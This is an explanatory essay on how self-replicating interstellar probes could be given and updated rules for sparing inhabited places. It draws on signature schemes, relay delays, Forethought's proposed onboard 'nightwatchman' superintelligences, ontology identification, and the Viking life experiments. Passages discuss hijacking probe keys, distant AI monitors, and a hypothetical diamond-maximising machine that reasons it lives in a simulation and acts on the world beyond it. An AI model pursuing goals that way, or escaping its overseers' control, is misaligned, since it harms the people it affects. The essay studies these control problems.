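The probe must be able to receive the message. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so it is 250,000 times weaker at 5,000 light years than at 10. The builders could use a more powerful transmitter, or the probe could build a larger antenna from local metal. Probes could also pass messages from star to star, but this requires machinery that stays behind and keeps working long after the copies have left. If each relay has a 99 per cent chance of working, a single chain of 500 relays delivers a message less than 1 per cent of the time, so each probe would need to receive signals from several neighbours.

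The probe also has to decide how long to listen before it digs, and where to get the metal for the antenna, since the latest rule might protect the ground it would mine. If it hears nothing, the builders may have nothing to add, a relay may have failed, or everybody at home may be dead. If the builders sent messages regularly, the probe would know from silence that something had gone wrong, but it would still have to work out what.

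The probe could use digital signatures to tell a real update from a forgery. The builders calculate a signature from the text of the update and a secret number called the private key, and the probe checks it with a matching public key that it carries. If anyone changes a word of the update, the check fails. The scheme is safe only if nobody can work out how to forge a signature from the public key for millions of years. A large enough quantum computer would break many of the signatures in common use today, and probes might meet strangers who know far more mathematics than the builders did.

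Some methods of authenticating messages are secure against any amount of computing power, but they require the sender and receiver to share a secret. If all the probes carried the same secret, anyone who captured one could send orders to the rest.

The builders could replace a weak signature scheme by sending a new one, signed with the old. If a forger's update reached a probe first, the probe would hold two incompatible updates with valid signatures. It could only choose between them by judging from their contents which one the builders were more likely to have sent.

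A valid signature shows that the sender had the key, but not that the sender should be obeyed. In the table, 295,000 years pass between the launch and the update, which is about as long as our species has existed. By then the key might belong to a government, a religion or a machine that the builders would have considered an enemy.

This difficulty arises in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. Forethought proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence that enforces a short list of prohibitions wherever the probe settles. "Legitimate authorities" would send the nightwatchmen policy changes, for example after a vote, but Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. It accepts that a code that is too hard to change could lock in a moral mistake,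 and that rogue actors could exploit one that is too easy to change.

The builders of a probe could let updates add protections but never remove them. A hijacker could then no longer open inhabited moons to mining, but could still stop the whole expansion by declaring every rock protected. The builders would also lose the power to correct a rule that was too cautious. Many useful updates would also add some protections and remove others. Suppose the old rule protects anything made of complex carbon compounds, and the new one protects anything that takes in energy to maintain itself. The new rule would protect some places that the old one left open to mining, and stop protecting others. To decide whether it is more protective overall, the probe would have to weigh the two groups of places against each other.

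The builders also need a rule for conflicting messages. "Obey the latest valid message" is simple, but it gives control to whoever most recently obtained the key. The builders could instead give five institutions a key each and require signatures from three. A thief with one key could not change the probe's instructions, but once three of the institutions had disappeared, nobody could. A probe that followed its instructions strictly would then ignore even an urgent and sensible warning from a surviving institution.

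Updates also interfere with the defences against copying errors. Neighbouring probes that compare instructions would reject the first one to receive an update, unless they could tell a signed revision from a mutation. If the builders had scrambled the construction plans with a key calculated from the mission instructions, the probe would have to unscramble them with the old key and scramble them again with a new one. A forged update that passed the signature check would go through the same steps, and the scrambling would then protect the forged instructions from copying errors.

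### Waiting for an answer

The builders could order a probe to leave a doubtful place alone until home replied. Near home the delay would be short, since waiting for a reply from 10 light years away adds 20 years to a generation of 600. But if a line of probes asked for a ruling at every stop and waited for it before building, the wait would be 20 years at the first stop, 40 at the second and 200,000 at the last. The waits would total about a billion years, compared with the six million years of the standard scenario. If the probes asked at only one stop in a thousand, the waits would add about a million years on average.

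While it waits, a probe could leave the doubtful moon alone, mine an asteroid elsewhere in the system and send its copies on. It would have to mine somewhere anyway, because machinery that waits 10,000 years needs spare parts. But it would then have to make the same kind of judgment about the asteroid, and make it by itself.

Conditions may also change during the wait. An essayist in The Space Review writes that in empires governed by dispatches, "a command could arrive after the facts had changed". Suppose a probe 5,000 light years from its builders found Earth 10,000 years ago, when a few people had begun to farm and live in villages, and asked whether this counted as a civilisation. The answer would arrive about now, when those villages no longer exist and the planet has more than eight billion people.

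In an emergency, waiting for the builders' permission has the same effect as being refused it. If the probe saw that an asteroid would strike an inhabited planet in 300 years and asked whether to deflect it, the answer would arrive 9,700 years after the impact.

The builders would also see only what the probe had chosen to measure and transmit. If they wanted to know whether the reef grew back after damage and the probe had not checked, they would wait another 10,000 years for an answer. A careful probe would send as much as it could and keep observing in the meantime, but it would still have to guess which observations might matter to people it could not consult.

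Above all, the probe has to recognise when it should ask the builders. If its criterion classes a living reef as limestone, nothing signals doubt, so the probe starts digging without asking. The builders could tell it to be cautious whenever its verdict is uncertain, which would help with puzzling cases but not with confident mistakes. Asking about every rock would catch those too, but it would take a billion years.

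### How much today's spacecraft decide for themselves

Mars rovers already have to act without immediate instructions. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, too long for anyone on Earth to steer a rover around a rock. NASA (2026) announced that on 11 October its Perseverance rover had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world. In *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, Gough (2026) gives the total as 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years and credits AutoNav, the rover's system for detecting hazards as it drives. AutoNav evaluated the ground for about 88 per cent of the distance the rover drove in its first Martian year.

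People still choose most of Perseverance's destinations. Even when the AI model Claude plotted a route of about 400 metres for the rover in December 2025, engineers on Earth checked the plan in a simulation before sending it. The rover can reject a slope as too steep because its engineers know what makes a rover tip over and can test the software on slopes on Earth. Its record is good evidence that a machine can travel alone through terrain nobody has visited, but much weaker evidence that a machine could decide alone what the terrain is worth.

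A signal takes about 120 million times as long to travel 5,000 light years as to reach Mars at its farthest from Earth. If the Perseverance rover stops in front of something strange, scientists can look at the pictures and change the plan within a day or so.

### Whether distant settlements would stay under control

Writers on space settlement disagree about how much power a home world would keep over its colonies. Most have in mind inhabited colonies, whose people can change their own aims. Their arguments also apply to probes if the instructions can drift or the probes can revise them.

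In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, a Nautilus article for general readers, Phil Torres expects settlers to diverge into many species and cultures that fear and fight one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, objects that this treats very different distances alike. Communication delays of minutes or hours inside the solar system are trivial. The reply argues that delays of years or decades among nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer, and that only delays of millennia or more would bring some of the consequences Torres describes.

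Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A radio signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so by that standard the builders would lose control at the first stop. By the reply's more hopeful standard, they might keep control out to several hundred light years. Most of the galaxy is beyond their control by either standard, since the probes pass 1,000 light years in their hundredth generation out of 10,000.

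Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, worries about disasters that one settlement could start and that would reach all the others. Examples include hostile self-copying machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If each of N independent settlements has a chance p of starting such a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. Stone would ban interstellar travel until someone works out how to prevent such disasters.

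In the discussion that followed, the philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple model of the trade-off. In it, each settled planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. The survivors can resettle a lost planet, so extra planets help at first. The risk of extinction per century falls from about 10 per cent with one planet to about seven in a million with six. After that, each new planet adds more danger than safety, and with a million planets the risk is 63 per cent. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the risk would fall and then rise for many other choices.

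Ord has long thought that humanity would want to bind its settlements to a common constitution, though he grants that this would not remove the risk of accidents. Other replies to Stone were more optimistic. Lukas Finnveden expects that people will have very capable AI, and plenty of time to look for solutions, before they can settle other stars. He mentions the possibility of sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing certain things. He also doubts that attackers would have the advantage in space, since a target could dodge unpredictably while a distant attacker was still aiming.

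These proposals send the controller with the probes instead of controlling them from home. Forethought does the same, arguing that justice "must be local" because a response from another galaxy could take millions of years. A nightwatchman would let no probe leave its system without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. A contributor to the forum discussion *Probability of s-risk* imagines something similar, with identical agents at every star that share the same values and act mostly on their own, like ants in a colony. None of these agents needs to wait for orders, but any mistake in their shared values would affect them all.

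Forethought recognises this danger and suggests building nightwatchmen to several different designs, but notes that more designs mean a greater chance that at least one is flawed. If each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, a single design has a 1 per cent chance of failing everywhere. With ten designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is nearly 10 per cent, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the stars. For a disaster like vacuum decay, which spreads from wherever it starts, the single design is safer. A bad criterion for life does harm only where a probe applies it, so the builders have a good reason to guard against that risk with several designs.

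A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested expanding in stages instead, so that people would get ten times more resources at each step and see what went wrong before the distances became large. The builders could do this by stopping the probes at 250 light years, the farthest distance at which rulings still arrive during the building time. About 230,000 stars lie within that distance. The builders could answer questions from probes at all of them, check a sample of the places where the probes had no doubt, and revise the criterion before letting any probe go further.

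## Why examples from home do not settle unseen cases

Suppose the builders took that precaution. They now have rulings on places around 230,000 stars, and are about to let the probes go on to the other hundred billion or so. As before, assume that the machines work, copy themselves exactly and obey. A probe may also spend centuries studying a moon before it digs, but it cannot get advice from home in time. The builders still have to write the criterion before they know what the probes will find.

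In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) use a similar device, though their subject is the ethics of reshaping the universe. They imagine a "cosmic genie" that can do anything the laws of physics allow but cannot do its own moral reasoning. People may ask it to follow a particular moral framework, but not to do whatever is right. They suggest asking it to preserve Earth and its surroundings and turn the rest of the accessible universe into whatever has the most moral value.

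The genie could carry out the first half of that wish without knowing what an animal is, because it only has to spare everything within a certain distance of the Sun. The second half is much harder to specify. If people wanted the galaxy filled with happy minds, the genie would have to work out which arrangements of matter are minds and which of those are happy. A probe that must spare inhabited places has the same difficulty, because no map made at home shows where they are.

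### What a criterion has to do

A probe that must not mine living reefs needs instruments that give different readings for a living reef and bare limestone. If the readings are identical, every rule based on them will treat the two alike. The builders can fix this with a better microscope.

The builders also have to make the word "living" refer to the right things. Even if the instruments recorded the position of every molecule in the reef, nothing in the record would be labelled "living". The builders have to connect the word to some pattern in the data, and they can only do so using things they have seen.

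The builders might all agree that a film of microbes is alive, yet disagree about whether it matters enough to stop a probe from scraping it off to reach the ore. Two teams could send the same instruments and the same definition of life and still want their probes to make opposite decisions. A microscope cannot settle how much a living thing matters or what "living" means.

### Counting the rules that fit

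Suppose the probe records whether each thing it finds is made of carbon compounds, depends on liquid water, copies itself, passes on variations and repairs damage. These five yes-or-no features allow 2⁵, or 32, kinds of thing. The builders have seen 20 of these kinds and labelled each "protect" or "may mine". A complete rule must label all 32. The other 12 could each get either label, so 2¹², or 4,096, different rules agree with all the builders' labels.

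For any one of the 12 unseen kinds, 2,048 of these rules protect it and 2,048 allow mining, so following the majority of rules would always give a tie. More examples of the same 20 kinds do not eliminate any rules, and a million labelled corals still cover only one kind. Labelling one new kind halves the number of surviving rules. But if temperature might matter too, and everything the builders labelled was warm, there are 64 kinds, of which the builders have labelled 20, and about 17.6 trillion rules fit.

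A cautious probe could decline to give a verdict wherever the surviving rules disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that a classifier that must never make a mistake cannot answer more cases than this. If it answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree, it contradicts one of them, and the labels don't exclude that one from being the true rule. With all 4,096 rules still possible, the probe has to decline on all 12 unseen kinds and can only look up the verdicts the builders have already given.

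Examples from home can narrow the possible rules further if the builders exclude some rules in advance. Suppose they are sure that a thing deserves protection exactly when it has every feature on a certain list, but don't know which of five features are on the list, so there are 32 possible lists. The builders protect a home example that has all five features, which is consistent with every list. They allow mining of a laboratory mixture that has every feature except inherited variation. Inherited variation must therefore be on the list, and 16 lists remain.

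All 16 lists allow mining of anything without inherited variation and protect anything with all five features. Two labels have now settled 17 of the 32 kinds. The lists differ on the other 15, such as something that passes on variations but lives without water.

Most of these verdicts come from the builders' assumption, so they are only as good as that assumption. An under-ice sea like the one imagined earlier, whose structures pass on no variations, is among the 17 settled kinds, so the probe would mine it.

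El-Yaniv and Wiener also calculated how often the cautious classifier would answer. If there are N kinds of thing and the builders exclude no rules, then after m examples drawn at random, with probability at least 1 − δ, it answers at least this share of further cases:

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 32 kinds and 1,000 examples, the classifier has a 95 per cent chance of answering at least 97.5 per cent of further cases, all correctly. The formula applies only to cases drawn from the same source as the examples. In a region where most things belong to kinds the builders never saw, a probe would still make no mistakes, but it might decline to answer nearly every time and so find nowhere to mine.

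With infinitely many possible rules, there may be no guarantee at all. In one of El-Yaniv and Wiener's examples, the true rule is a straight line separating two groups of points, which lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other. However many points somebody labels, a line that fits them could still put any new point in either group, so the cautious classifier never labels one. With other arrangements, such as points scattered in bell-shaped clouds, it can label a growing share of new points as the examples accumulate.

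### Why simple rules help

Most people choosing among 4,096 rules would prefer a short one, with good reason. Only 12 rules use at most one feature: protect everything, protect nothing, or, for each feature, protect whatever has it or whatever lacks it. If the builders had chosen their 20 labels by tossing coins, the chance that any of these 12 rules would fit all the labels would be at most 12 in 2²⁰, or about one in 87,000. So if "protect whatever passes on variations" fits them all, the fit is very unlikely to be an accident. A long rule with a clause for every exception can fit any labels, so its fit is much weaker evidence.

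No other one-feature rule could fit the same 20 labels, because any two of the 12 rules disagree on at least 16 of the 32 kinds. Preferring the simplest rule therefore selects a single rule, but only among rules written in terms of the five features the builders chose.

A different choice of features can change which rule is simplest. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its genes from right-handed sugars. One team of builders might record the handedness of the amino acids and of the sugars, while another might record the handedness of the amino acids and whether the sugars have the opposite handedness. Both records contain the same information, since each can be worked out from the other.

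For the first team, "the sugars are right-handed" is a one-feature rule, while "the sugars and amino acids have opposite handedness" needs two clauses, one for right-handed sugars with left-handed amino acids and one for the reverse. For the second team it is the other way round. All life on Earth fits both rules, but a mirror-image microbe, with left-handed sugars and right-handed amino acids, fits only the second rule. If both teams followed the advice to prefer the simpler rule, their probes could give opposite verdicts on that microbe.

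### A machine told to make diamonds

The features belong to the builders' ontology, the basic things and properties they use to describe the world. A probe that studies the galaxy for millions of years may improve on the builders' physics, and their terms may then have no obvious counterpart in its theories. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing machines that are part of the world they reason about, lists such "ontological crises" as unsolved.

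*Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site about mathematics and AI, explains the difficulty using a machine told to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. In the example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The machine's model of the world has an entry for each atom, with a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers tell the machine to maximise the number of 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

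Then the machine discovers nuclei. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no entries of type 6. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and some electrons around it, and would go on making diamonds. The machine has no instruction to reinterpret its goal this way. If it runs the old count on the new model, it gets zero whatever it does.

If the programmers had made the machine unable to give up the atomic model, it would have to explain the results of quantum experiments in terms of atoms alone. Its simplest explanation would be that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating everything the machine observes. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess what it would do to our world.

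Programmers might also know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find them in a model the machine built for itself. According to Arbital, this will probably cause trouble much sooner than new physics will, because a machine may find a more efficient way to represent solid objects long before it overturns atomic theory. An improvement to a probe's own software could therefore break the link between the word "reef" and whatever represents reefs in its model.

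The discovery of nuclei also raises the question of whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond, which the programmers could not have asked. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same kind of bonds. More physics will not settle the question, because the physical facts are not in dispute. Arbital compares it to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of how much we should care about it. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide which of them matter to us. A definition that looked purely factual may need a value judgment when a case fits only part of it.

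Even if its programmers were near enough to ask, the machine would first have to identify them in its new model, and "programmer" may be as hard to translate into that model as "carbon".

A commenter on the Arbital article objected that the problem comes from the choice of example. The commenter argued that defining a goal by hand in terms of the machine's own entries obviously won't work, but that a machine that had learned from experience what "diamond" refers to could use the same method to work out what it refers to under the new physics.

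This answers the question about protons well, since such a machine would very likely work out that carbon atoms have six of them. It is less convincing on carbon-14, because how people used the word "carbon" before anyone knew about neutrons does not settle whether carbon-14 counts. A probe at another star would also have no one to teach it about things only it had seen.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

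*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a procedure for translating a goal from an old model to a new one. The goal assigns a value, U, to each state in the old model. The procedure looks for a map, φ, from each state in the new model to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. The value of a new state is the average of U over those old states, weighted by those probabilities.

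To find φ, the procedure also looks for a map in the other direction, and chooses the pair that best allows either model to stand in for the other. If a machine translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get something close to the new model's own prediction. The two models' predictions of what the machine's sensors will show should also match. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and adds it up in both directions.

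The test case is a machine in a corridor that it believes has four places in a row. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five places.

In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched each end with the same end in the old model. It matched the new second place with the old second and the new fourth with the old third, and split the new middle place about equally between those two old places. The goal carried over as hoped, with a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else.

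That goal was easy to translate because both models have a right end and the machine can detect when it is there. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the machine's inability to tell which of two old places the middle one resembles, not from a judgment that the middle place is half as good. If a probe gave a moon half the value of one with life, it would still have to decide whether to mine that moon.

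De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, takes too much computing for large ones, and assumes that the machine keeps the same sensors and motors.

Some concepts should survive a change of model without this kind of repair. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they will see but explain them using different hidden quantities. They ask when Alice can be sure that anyone who knew the value of Bob's quantity could work out hers.

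They divide the observations into two or more parts and set two conditions. Once Alice knows her quantity, one part must give her no further information about another. She must also be able to work out the quantity from any one part alone. The temperature of a gas that has settled down approximately meets both conditions. Alice can work out the temperature from any sizeable sample, and once she knows it, the detailed state of one sample gives her no further information about that of another sample some distance away.

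Wentworth and Lorell proved that a quantity meeting these conditions always translates, and that Alice can't be sure any other quantity will. To see why, suppose Bob uses the whole first part of the observations as his hidden quantity. The rules allow this because once he knows the first part, he can't learn anything more about the second by looking at the first again. Alice's quantity must then follow from the first part alone. Bob could equally have chosen the second part, so her quantity must follow from that alone too.

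This is encouraging for words such as "hot". "Inhabited" might also pass on a planet where every square kilometre of ground shows signs of life, but it would fail on a moon whose only inhabitants live around one hot spring, because most samples would show no signs of life. Wentworth and Lorell point out that quantities meeting both conditions do not always exist. Their theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree about what they will observe. It can show that the builders and the probe mean the same thing by a word in familiar cases, but not how the probe should extend the word to a case the builders never considered.

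### Whether a safe method could extend its own examples

Perhaps the builders do not need to find the whole criterion themselves. They could send a learning method that starts from the home examples, goes a small and very safe step beyond them, and then treats its own answers as further examples. In 2022, a group of researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, argued that a method able to do this would be suspiciously powerful. They were not writing about probes. They wanted to know how people could get truthful answers from an AI model whose workings they did not understand, for example about whether a diamond was still in a vault after the AI had carried out a complicated security plan. Their argument goes like this:

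1. Take a yes-or-no question about facts, and an "easy set" of cases in which people can answer it without error.
2. Suppose a method can learn from labelled cases in the easy set and is safe, in the sense that it never answers yes when the truth is no. It may answer no when the truth is yes.
3. Suppose it also generalises, so that it answers yes to at least one case outside the easy set.
4. Because the method is safe, that answer must be correct. People can add the case to the easy set and run the method again, if necessary on a new AI model trained with different sensor data.
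5. If they can always find a suitable model, the process can come to rest only when the method answers every case correctly.

A probe might have to judge whether a place is free of anything its builders would want to protect. It could destroy a reef if it wrongly decides that the place is, whereas the opposite mistake would mean missing out on some ore.

The researchers found the last step hard to believe. Some cases would be so unfamiliar that people would change their concepts on meeting them, and how people change a concept depends on what they want it for. One of the researchers had been at a paragliding event that distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. People at the event could reasonably have adjusted the categories in several ways, and they chose based on their goals. A method that handled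 every such case correctly would have to know a good deal about people's goals, but it is hard to see how it could learn this from examples that contained only answers to factual questions.

A method could avoid the hardest cases by going some way beyond its examples and then stopping, but the researchers argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people value. They imagined a plan for robotic surgery that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. All its organs would work, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the opposite handedness to those in every food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would be baffled, and an autopsy would seem to show a healthy animal.

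A method that classified the mirrored dog as healthy would be applying the word too broadly. Yet moving or rotating a dog does it no harm, and nobody minds if a diamond is mirrored. Geometry alone gives no reason to treat mirroring as dangerous for dogs but harmless for diamonds, so the method would also need information about what people value in each.

The example depends on facts as well as values. The researchers acknowledged that a machine that understood biology could predict that the dog would starve. They worried that people might only think to ask whether the dog was healthy, leaving the machine to infer for itself that being unable to eat was relevant.

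### Objections to the argument

The researchers had hoped to prove that no such method could exist. They did not reach a formal result, and they said both halves of the argument might be wrong. Readers suggested several places where the argument might fail.

Many objected that repetition cannot create information. A perfect reasoner would draw every justified conclusion from the labels in the first round and learn nothing by treating those conclusions as new data. The researchers agreed that no scheme could do better than perfect reasoning from the original examples, but replied that the rounds might be steps in a long calculation and that nobody knew how much information the original examples contained.

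El-Yaniv and Wiener's analysis makes the objection precise when the set of allowed rules stays fixed. A method that must never give a false yes can answer yes only where every allowed rule that fits the labels gives yes. Adding those answers to the labels eliminates no rules, so the second round gives the same answers as the first. In the earlier example with lists of features, the probe would settle 17 kinds and no more, however often it repeated the process.

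Getting further requires new labels or a different set of allowed rules. In the 2022 argument, each round can use a new AI model, which can change the allowed rules. The new model may also have learned something new about the world, but nobody has labelled the unfamiliar cases for it. Its answers on those cases depend on its assumptions about which rules are possible, and those assumptions could be wrong.

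No real method is perfectly safe either. If each round independently has a 99 per cent chance of adding only correct answers, the chance that 100 rounds all do so is about 37 per cent. The researchers proposed training several models on different kinds of data, such as video and sound, and accepting a yes only when every model gave that answer. A critic replied that the models could still make the same mistakes, since different sensors observe the same world.

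A method could also keep improving without ever becoming useful. The researchers also gave the example of a program that decides whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology. One critic imagined a method that learned in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of the essay. Each round, it would answer some new cases correctly but make no progress on difficult essays. A probe might similarly learn to judge moons with one more crater each round. The researchers accepted that they might need a stronger condition, such as requiring each round to settle a certain share of the remaining cases.

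Another critic thought that the argument had shifted from cases that have objective answers to cases in which the meaning of the question is in doubt. If the researchers had excluded the doubtful cases at the start, as they said they would, a method could have settled all the others without any information about people's values. This seems right, and it makes the last step much less mysterious. The method would still need a way to identify which cases to exclude.

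Some readers therefore suggested that the method should leave ambiguous cases unanswered. If a plan would take a diamond apart molecule by molecule and put it back together, the method could report uncertainty about whether this was the same diamond. People could then choose a plan that obviously left the diamond untouched. The researchers agreed, but thought it would be hard to build a method that withheld answers in the right cases. The mirrored dog would not look ambiguous to someone who had never heard of molecular handedness. Programmers could add a special rule against mirroring, but the researchers expected similar cases to turn up.

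Leaving doubtful places alone would still be a sensible policy for a probe. Unlike a surgeon, who has a particular patient to treat, a probe may have thousands of asteroids to choose from and only has to find enough that are plainly barren. The policy fails if a place the builders would have protected looks plainly barren to the probe.

### Recognising an unfamiliar case

Machine learning researchers call a version of this problem out-of-distribution detection. They train a system on familiar examples and want it to flag anything of a different kind, such as road conditions absent from a self-driving car's training data. Existing methods work reasonably well on standard tests. But Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no method can learn to do this reliably. They add that some of the conditions behind these results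 may not hold in practice.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions make it possible to detect unfamiliar cases. Detection is possible if every unfamiliar case is more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. A system can then accept a new case if it lies within that distance of an example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar case, and false alarms will become rare as examples accumulate. Assuming only that familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap is not enough, because any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two.

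The builders of a probe would have to decide how to measure the difference between a new case and the examples from home. Mirroring a dog leaves the distance between every pair of its atoms unchanged, so a system that compared dogs by weight, organ size or atomic spacing would find no difference between the mirrored dog and the original. A system that compared handedness would detect the difference, but it would also flag a left-handed quartz crystal if it had only seen right-handed ones. When a reader suggested out-of-distribution detection in the 2022 discussion, one of the researchers replied that it would have to pick out cases that were unusual in ways that mattered to people.

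The 2022 argument rests on the assumption that the examples contain only facts, but a probe's builders could also label examples according to what they care about. They could record, for instance, whether an animal can feed itself or whether a reef can grow back after damage, and such labels would probably have saved the dog.

But these labels also come from home, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Builders can decide how much they care about 20 of the 32 kinds without deciding about the other 12, and they may have no settled opinion about some of those until they see one. Unless the probe has a method for revising its rule, it will have to accept whatever result the rule produces.

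## Recognising life and choosing what to study

The search for life on Mars is the closest thing to a real test of a criterion written on Earth and applied elsewhere. In 1976 NASA landed two spacecraft of the same design, Viking 1 and Viking 2, on the Martian plains Chryse and Utopia. Before launch, the mission's scientists had decided which results would count as signs of life and had practised on soils from Earth. Fifty years later, scientists still disagree about whether the experiments detected life.

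### What the Viking landers measured

Each Viking lander carried three biology experiments. All three tested for metabolism, the chemistry by which living things feed and grow, so they would have missed any organism that stayed dormant.

The labelled-release experiment dripped a weak nutrient solution onto a soil sample. The nutrients contained radioactive carbon, so if microbes consumed them, radioactive carbon dioxide should appear in the air above the soil. According to *Clays and the Origin of Life*, the nutrients were seven molecules that the Miller-Urey laboratory experiment had produced without any living things. Microbes on another planet might well have encountered the same molecules, but the test could still detect them only if they consumed carbon compounds dissolved in water.

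Gas appeared almost immediately at both sites. To rule out ordinary chemistry, the scientists had the landers heat other soil samples to 160 °C for three hours, enough to kill any known microbe, before adding the nutrients. Those samples gave off virtually no gas. *Analysis of evidence of Mars life* (2007) points out that with this result, the experiment had met all the criteria the team set before the mission for detecting microbes.

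Healthy microbes should have consumed a second dose of nutrients too, but it produced no new burst of gas. The 2007 paper objects that the criteria did not mention a second dose. That is true, but the result is still evidence.

The gas-exchange experiment moistened the soil, monitored the gases above it and detected a burst of oxygen. *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited* (McKay, Quinn and Stoker, 2025) reports that the soil still released about half as much oxygen after 3.5 hours at 145 °C, which makes microbes an unlikely source.

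The carbon-assimilation experiment looked for organisms that build organic matter from gas, as plants do. It kept soil in a chamber with radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide for 120 hours, usually under a lamp. It then flushed out the gas at 120 °C, heated the soil to about 635 °C to break up any organic matter, and caught the fragments in a trap. Spacek, Abraham and Benner (2026), in *The case for extant life on Mars*, count seven significant signals in nine usable runs. The strongest corresponded to the carbon in about a thousand bacteria. Heating the soil to 175 °C beforehand reduced the signal by seven eighths. The experiment's own scientists thought the signal too heat-resistant to come from life.

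### The missing organic molecules

Most scientists at the time gave more weight to a fourth instrument, which heated soil and identified the vapours. It found no organic molecules that the team accepted as Martian, even at parts per billion. Viking's project scientist, Gerald Soffen, took this result to mean that there was no life ("No bodies, no life", quoted in Cooper, 2026, *Did the Viking missions discover life on Mars 50 years ago?*).

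The result was surprising even if Mars has no life. Stoker (2023), in *Life on Mars, can we detect it?*, notes that meteorites, comets and dust constantly deliver organic compounds to Mars, and that these could make up as much as 2 per cent of the soil. Scientists therefore supposed that the soil contained a strong oxidant, a chemical that breaks down organic matter. The oxidant could also have broken down the labelled nutrients, which would explain the gas without microbes.

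The missing molecules were weaker evidence against sparse microbial life than they seemed. David (2026), in *Did Viking 1 find life on Mars 50 years ago?*, quotes an estimate of roughly 1,000 cells per gram of soil. By Spacek and colleagues' figures, the carbon in that many bacteria would make up about 0.12 parts per billion of the soil, which is probably too little for the instrument to detect. Dead cells and waste would add to the total, but nobody knows by how much.

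In 2008 NASA's Phoenix lander found that about 0.5 per cent of the soil at its landing site was perchlorate, a compound of chlorine and oxygen. NASA JPL's *Missing Piece Inspires New Look at Mars Puzzle* explains that perchlorate can sit alongside organic molecules for billions of years without breaking them down, but destroys them rapidly when heated. Viking's instrument heated its soil samples, so it probably destroyed the organic molecules it was meant to detect.

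The Viking landers detected the remains of organic molecules in Martian soil. When heated, the soil gave off small amounts of two chlorine compounds, chloromethane and dichloromethane. Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues (2025), in *Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis*, recount that the Viking team first said the chloromethane might be Martian, but later listed it as contamination from Earth. In 2010 Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues showed that heating organic matter with perchlorate produces chloromethane. Rovers have since found organic molecules elsewhere on Mars.

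The main argument against life was therefore much weaker, but perchlorate also offered a better explanation of the gas. McKay and colleagues describe how cosmic rays turn some of it into hypochlorite, a relative of household bleach, and leave oxygen trapped in the soil. Water would release the oxygen, and the hypochlorite would react with one of the labelled nutrients to form a compound that breaks down and gives off carbon dioxide. In the laboratory, this reaction reproduces the timing of the gas release Viking recorded. Heat destroys hypochlorite, so the heated samples would give no gas whether hypochlorite or microbes had caused the original reaction.

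Laboratory experiments have not yet reproduced one result. Soil that a lander had stored in the dark for about 141 Martian days, at 10 to 26 °C, gave off no labelled gas. Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, who designed the labelled-release experiment, considered this a key sign of life. McKay and colleagues suggest that the hypochlorite slowly decomposed in storage, which is plausible but untested under the same conditions.

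Benner and colleagues propose that Mars has bacteria that make oxygen by photosynthesis and store it to use when they next wake. This would account for the results of all three biology experiments. They and Spacek also suspect that perchlorate burned much of the organic matter in the carbon-assimilation experiment before it reached the trap. About a hundred times as much radioactive carbon escaped the trap as stayed in it, so the soil might have made far more organic matter than anyone thought. But alkaline soil can also absorb carbon dioxide and release it when heated, as the experiment's team found in tests before launch. McKay and colleagues leave this experiment out of their perchlorate explanation, partly because, they say, its samples did not get hot enough to decompose perchlorate. That seems wrong for the last step, which was hotter than the 500 °C at which the organics instrument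 produced its chlorine compounds.

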